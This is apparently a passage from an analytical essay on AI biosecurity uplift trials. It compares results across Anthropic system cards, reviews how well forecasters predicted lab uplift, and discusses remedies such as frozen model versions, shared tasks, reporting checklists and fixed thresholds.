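The virology trial continued in 2026, and the control group again makes the results hard to compare. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview", a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was below 2 with an almost identical score of 0.668, so its control group must have averaged at least 0.33. If the two trials used the same task and marking scheme, most of the apparent jump in uplift came from a weaker control group. The word "agentic" raises another doubt, since it may mean that the model did most of the work itself.

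The counts of critical errors are just as puzzling. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average. If the list of 18 possible errors was the same, that would be low enough to count as a signal of concern under the Opus 4.5 criteria. People with Opus 4.6 made 6.6, more than the 5.8 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 might be less helpful, but the groups were small and the trial may have changed, so chance or different conditions seem at least as likely to explain the difference.

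Anthropic has also changed its tests. It tested Opus 4.5 on "creative biology" with automated questions, while a later Anthropic card lists an uplift trial on that subject alongside the virology trial. This is probably an improvement, but there is no earlier creative biology trial to compare the new one to.

*claude fable 5*, a repost of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, explains that the two products share the same parameters but that Fable 5 has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety filters don't intervene, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. An uplift result for Mythos 5 in biology could therefore be badly wrong for Fable 5, even though both run the same network.

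For Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison of capabilities, and judged that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes the reasoning as being that Opus 5 is roughly as capable as Mythos, so it doesn't pass any threshold that Mythos didn't pass. He accepts this, provided that someone has confirmed that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer.

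This applies claim 4 by using standalone ability to carry a result from one model to the next. Anthropic had done something similar with Opus 4.5. People in the trial used an earlier version, and automated tests suggested that the released version performed equally well. The inference seems safe between two versions of one chatbot, but it would be much weaker between a chatbot and an agent with the same standalone score, because people might be able to use far more of that ability with one than with the other.

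### How well people predict uplift

Experts might be able to predict a new system's uplift by combining test scores with what they know about people and laboratories. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested this on Active Site's laboratory trial. Before anyone knew the result, they asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

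| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a lot. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance.

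The ratio of medians is a crude measure, but by it the virologists came closest to predicting the effect of AI. Their big mistake was to expect nearly a third of novices to succeed without it. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. Forecasters who are good at predicting what novices can do may therefore be no better at predicting what AI adds, and predicting uplift requires both.

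Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and questioned them again. Most of the 65 who replied lowered their forecasts for future trials. The forecasters now expected the next systems to do only slightly better than the last ones. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI arm would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in a repeat in 2030.

The forecasters' caution may give too much weight to a single trial in which only four people with AI succeeded. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and the later analysis by RAND and SecureBio found that newer models no longer made several of the older models' mistakes. But the forecasters had just learned that strong benchmark scores didn't guarantee success in the lab, so some caution was reasonable.

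A repeat of the same size probably couldn't show whether the rate had risen. Researchers would need about 340 people in each AI arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5.2 to 11 per cent between two trials, and Active Site had 77. Even if the forecasters are right about 2030, a trial of that size that year might find no clear change.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. These are only opinions, but they suggest that even a perfect prediction of the next trial's result would leave a lot of uncertainty about what it means.

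### Proposed remedies

#### Frozen versions

Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a system for the length of a study, and label every change to its configuration. *Principles and Guidelines* also tells researchers to fix the version they test. This would solve most of the problem of intervention fidelity, and developers could do it through a secure research service without releasing anything sensitive.

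To keep the treatment constant, researchers would have to freeze the whole system, including the tools around the model. When Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff about Opus 4.5, most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the programming tool through which they used it. These self-reports are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, changing the tool during a study could change the treatment even if the model stayed the same.

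Freezing a system lets researchers include it in a later trial and compare it directly with a newer one, although it doesn't make the old result apply to the newer system. Suppose system A had an uplift of 10 points in an old trial. A new trial gives some participants A, some the newer system B, and some neither, and finds an uplift of 16 points for A and 26 for B. Chance aside, B improves on A by 10 points. Without A in the new trial, researchers would have compared B's 26 points with A's old 10 and credited B with an improvement of 16. The extra 6 points, chance aside, come from something else that changed between the trials, such as more practised participants.

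The extra arm would also reveal whether the older system's first result was exaggerated, a problem that isn't specific to AI. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects they find are typically less than half the original size. A newer system could therefore look worse than an older one only because the older one's effect was overestimated.

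An extra study arm costs money, and developers may not want to keep old systems running. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests taking advantage of the staged releases that companies often use. If a company chose at random who got the new version first, researchers could compare it with the old version among ordinary users at little extra cost. This would suit studies of productivity better than studies of misuse, because a dangerous model would already be in public use before the study could show that it was dangerous.

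#### Shared tasks

Some interviewees want organisations to build a common library of tasks, so that they share the cost of good tasks and two studies of different systems could at least use the same ones. Anthropic's series shows why this would help, since the company changed the task just when people would have wanted to compare Opus 4.5 with its predecessors. Interviewees also suggest scoring the steps within each task, and asking experts and officials before the study what a given result would imply about the real world.

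A shared task can become less useful over time, however. If 40 per cent of people finish it without AI and nearly everyone finishes with either of two systems, both systems will have an uplift of about 60 percentage points even if one is much better. Anthropic already learns little from one test of virology questions, because even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' score. Later models may also have been trained on published tasks. A library could retire some tasks each year and keep others for comparison, as examination boards do, but organisations are least willing to share dangerous tasks. One task also wouldn't suit every kind of system, since a protein-design tool has almost no chance to help with a written planning exercise.

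#### Reporting standards

Readers can't judge whether two results are comparable if the researchers don't report their methods. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that it is often impossible to tell from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for such reports, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts. The items to report include the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the results and how long the developer had to interpret them before release.

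STREAM's main checklist is for benchmarks and covers the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have run a poor study. But two of its requirements would be especially useful for claim 4. They require developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and to predict how models will perform in the near future. If developers did this before each uplift trial, everyone could see how often results for one system predict results for the next.

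*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines and was written for trials with people. It proposes that researchers make stronger claims only as others become able to check them. Researchers would first disclose what they did and then share their data and materials. An independent party would then verify them, and finally other researchers would repeat the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, as the paper acknowledges.

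#### Thresholds fixed in advance

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a framework intended to make the verdicts themselves comparable. Under this framework, an improvement is material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the measure's range, both for people who use the model from the start and for people who use it to revise an earlier plan. They applied these criteria to the work of 527 participants.

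They also used the framework to compare two versions of a model. After the first version exceeded the criteria in the radiological domain, the developers changed its training and its content filters, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded them. Using the same criteria before and after is better than a series in which everything changes at once. But because the criteria require statistical significance, the verdict depends on the number of participants. In a retest with far fewer people, the model could produce the same improvement and still not exceed the criteria. Researchers who compare versions should therefore report the size of each improvement and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

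Gupta and colleagues expect the scoring, thresholds and scenarios to need recalibrating as models improve, but they think the overall structure will last. They are probably right. Even so, if researchers change the threshold between two verdicts of "no material uplift", the verdicts will mean different things unless the researchers also apply the new threshold to the old data.

Some of the criteria also suit only AI that gives instructions in conversation. For an overall finding of uplift, the model must exceed the criterion for material uplift and several others. One is whether its instructions are as good as an expert teacher's. Another is a keyword check for technical instructions in its conversations with participants. A tool that returned only protein designs would fail both, however much it helped people. The criterion for material uplift avoids this problem because it depends only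 on experts' marks for what people produced.
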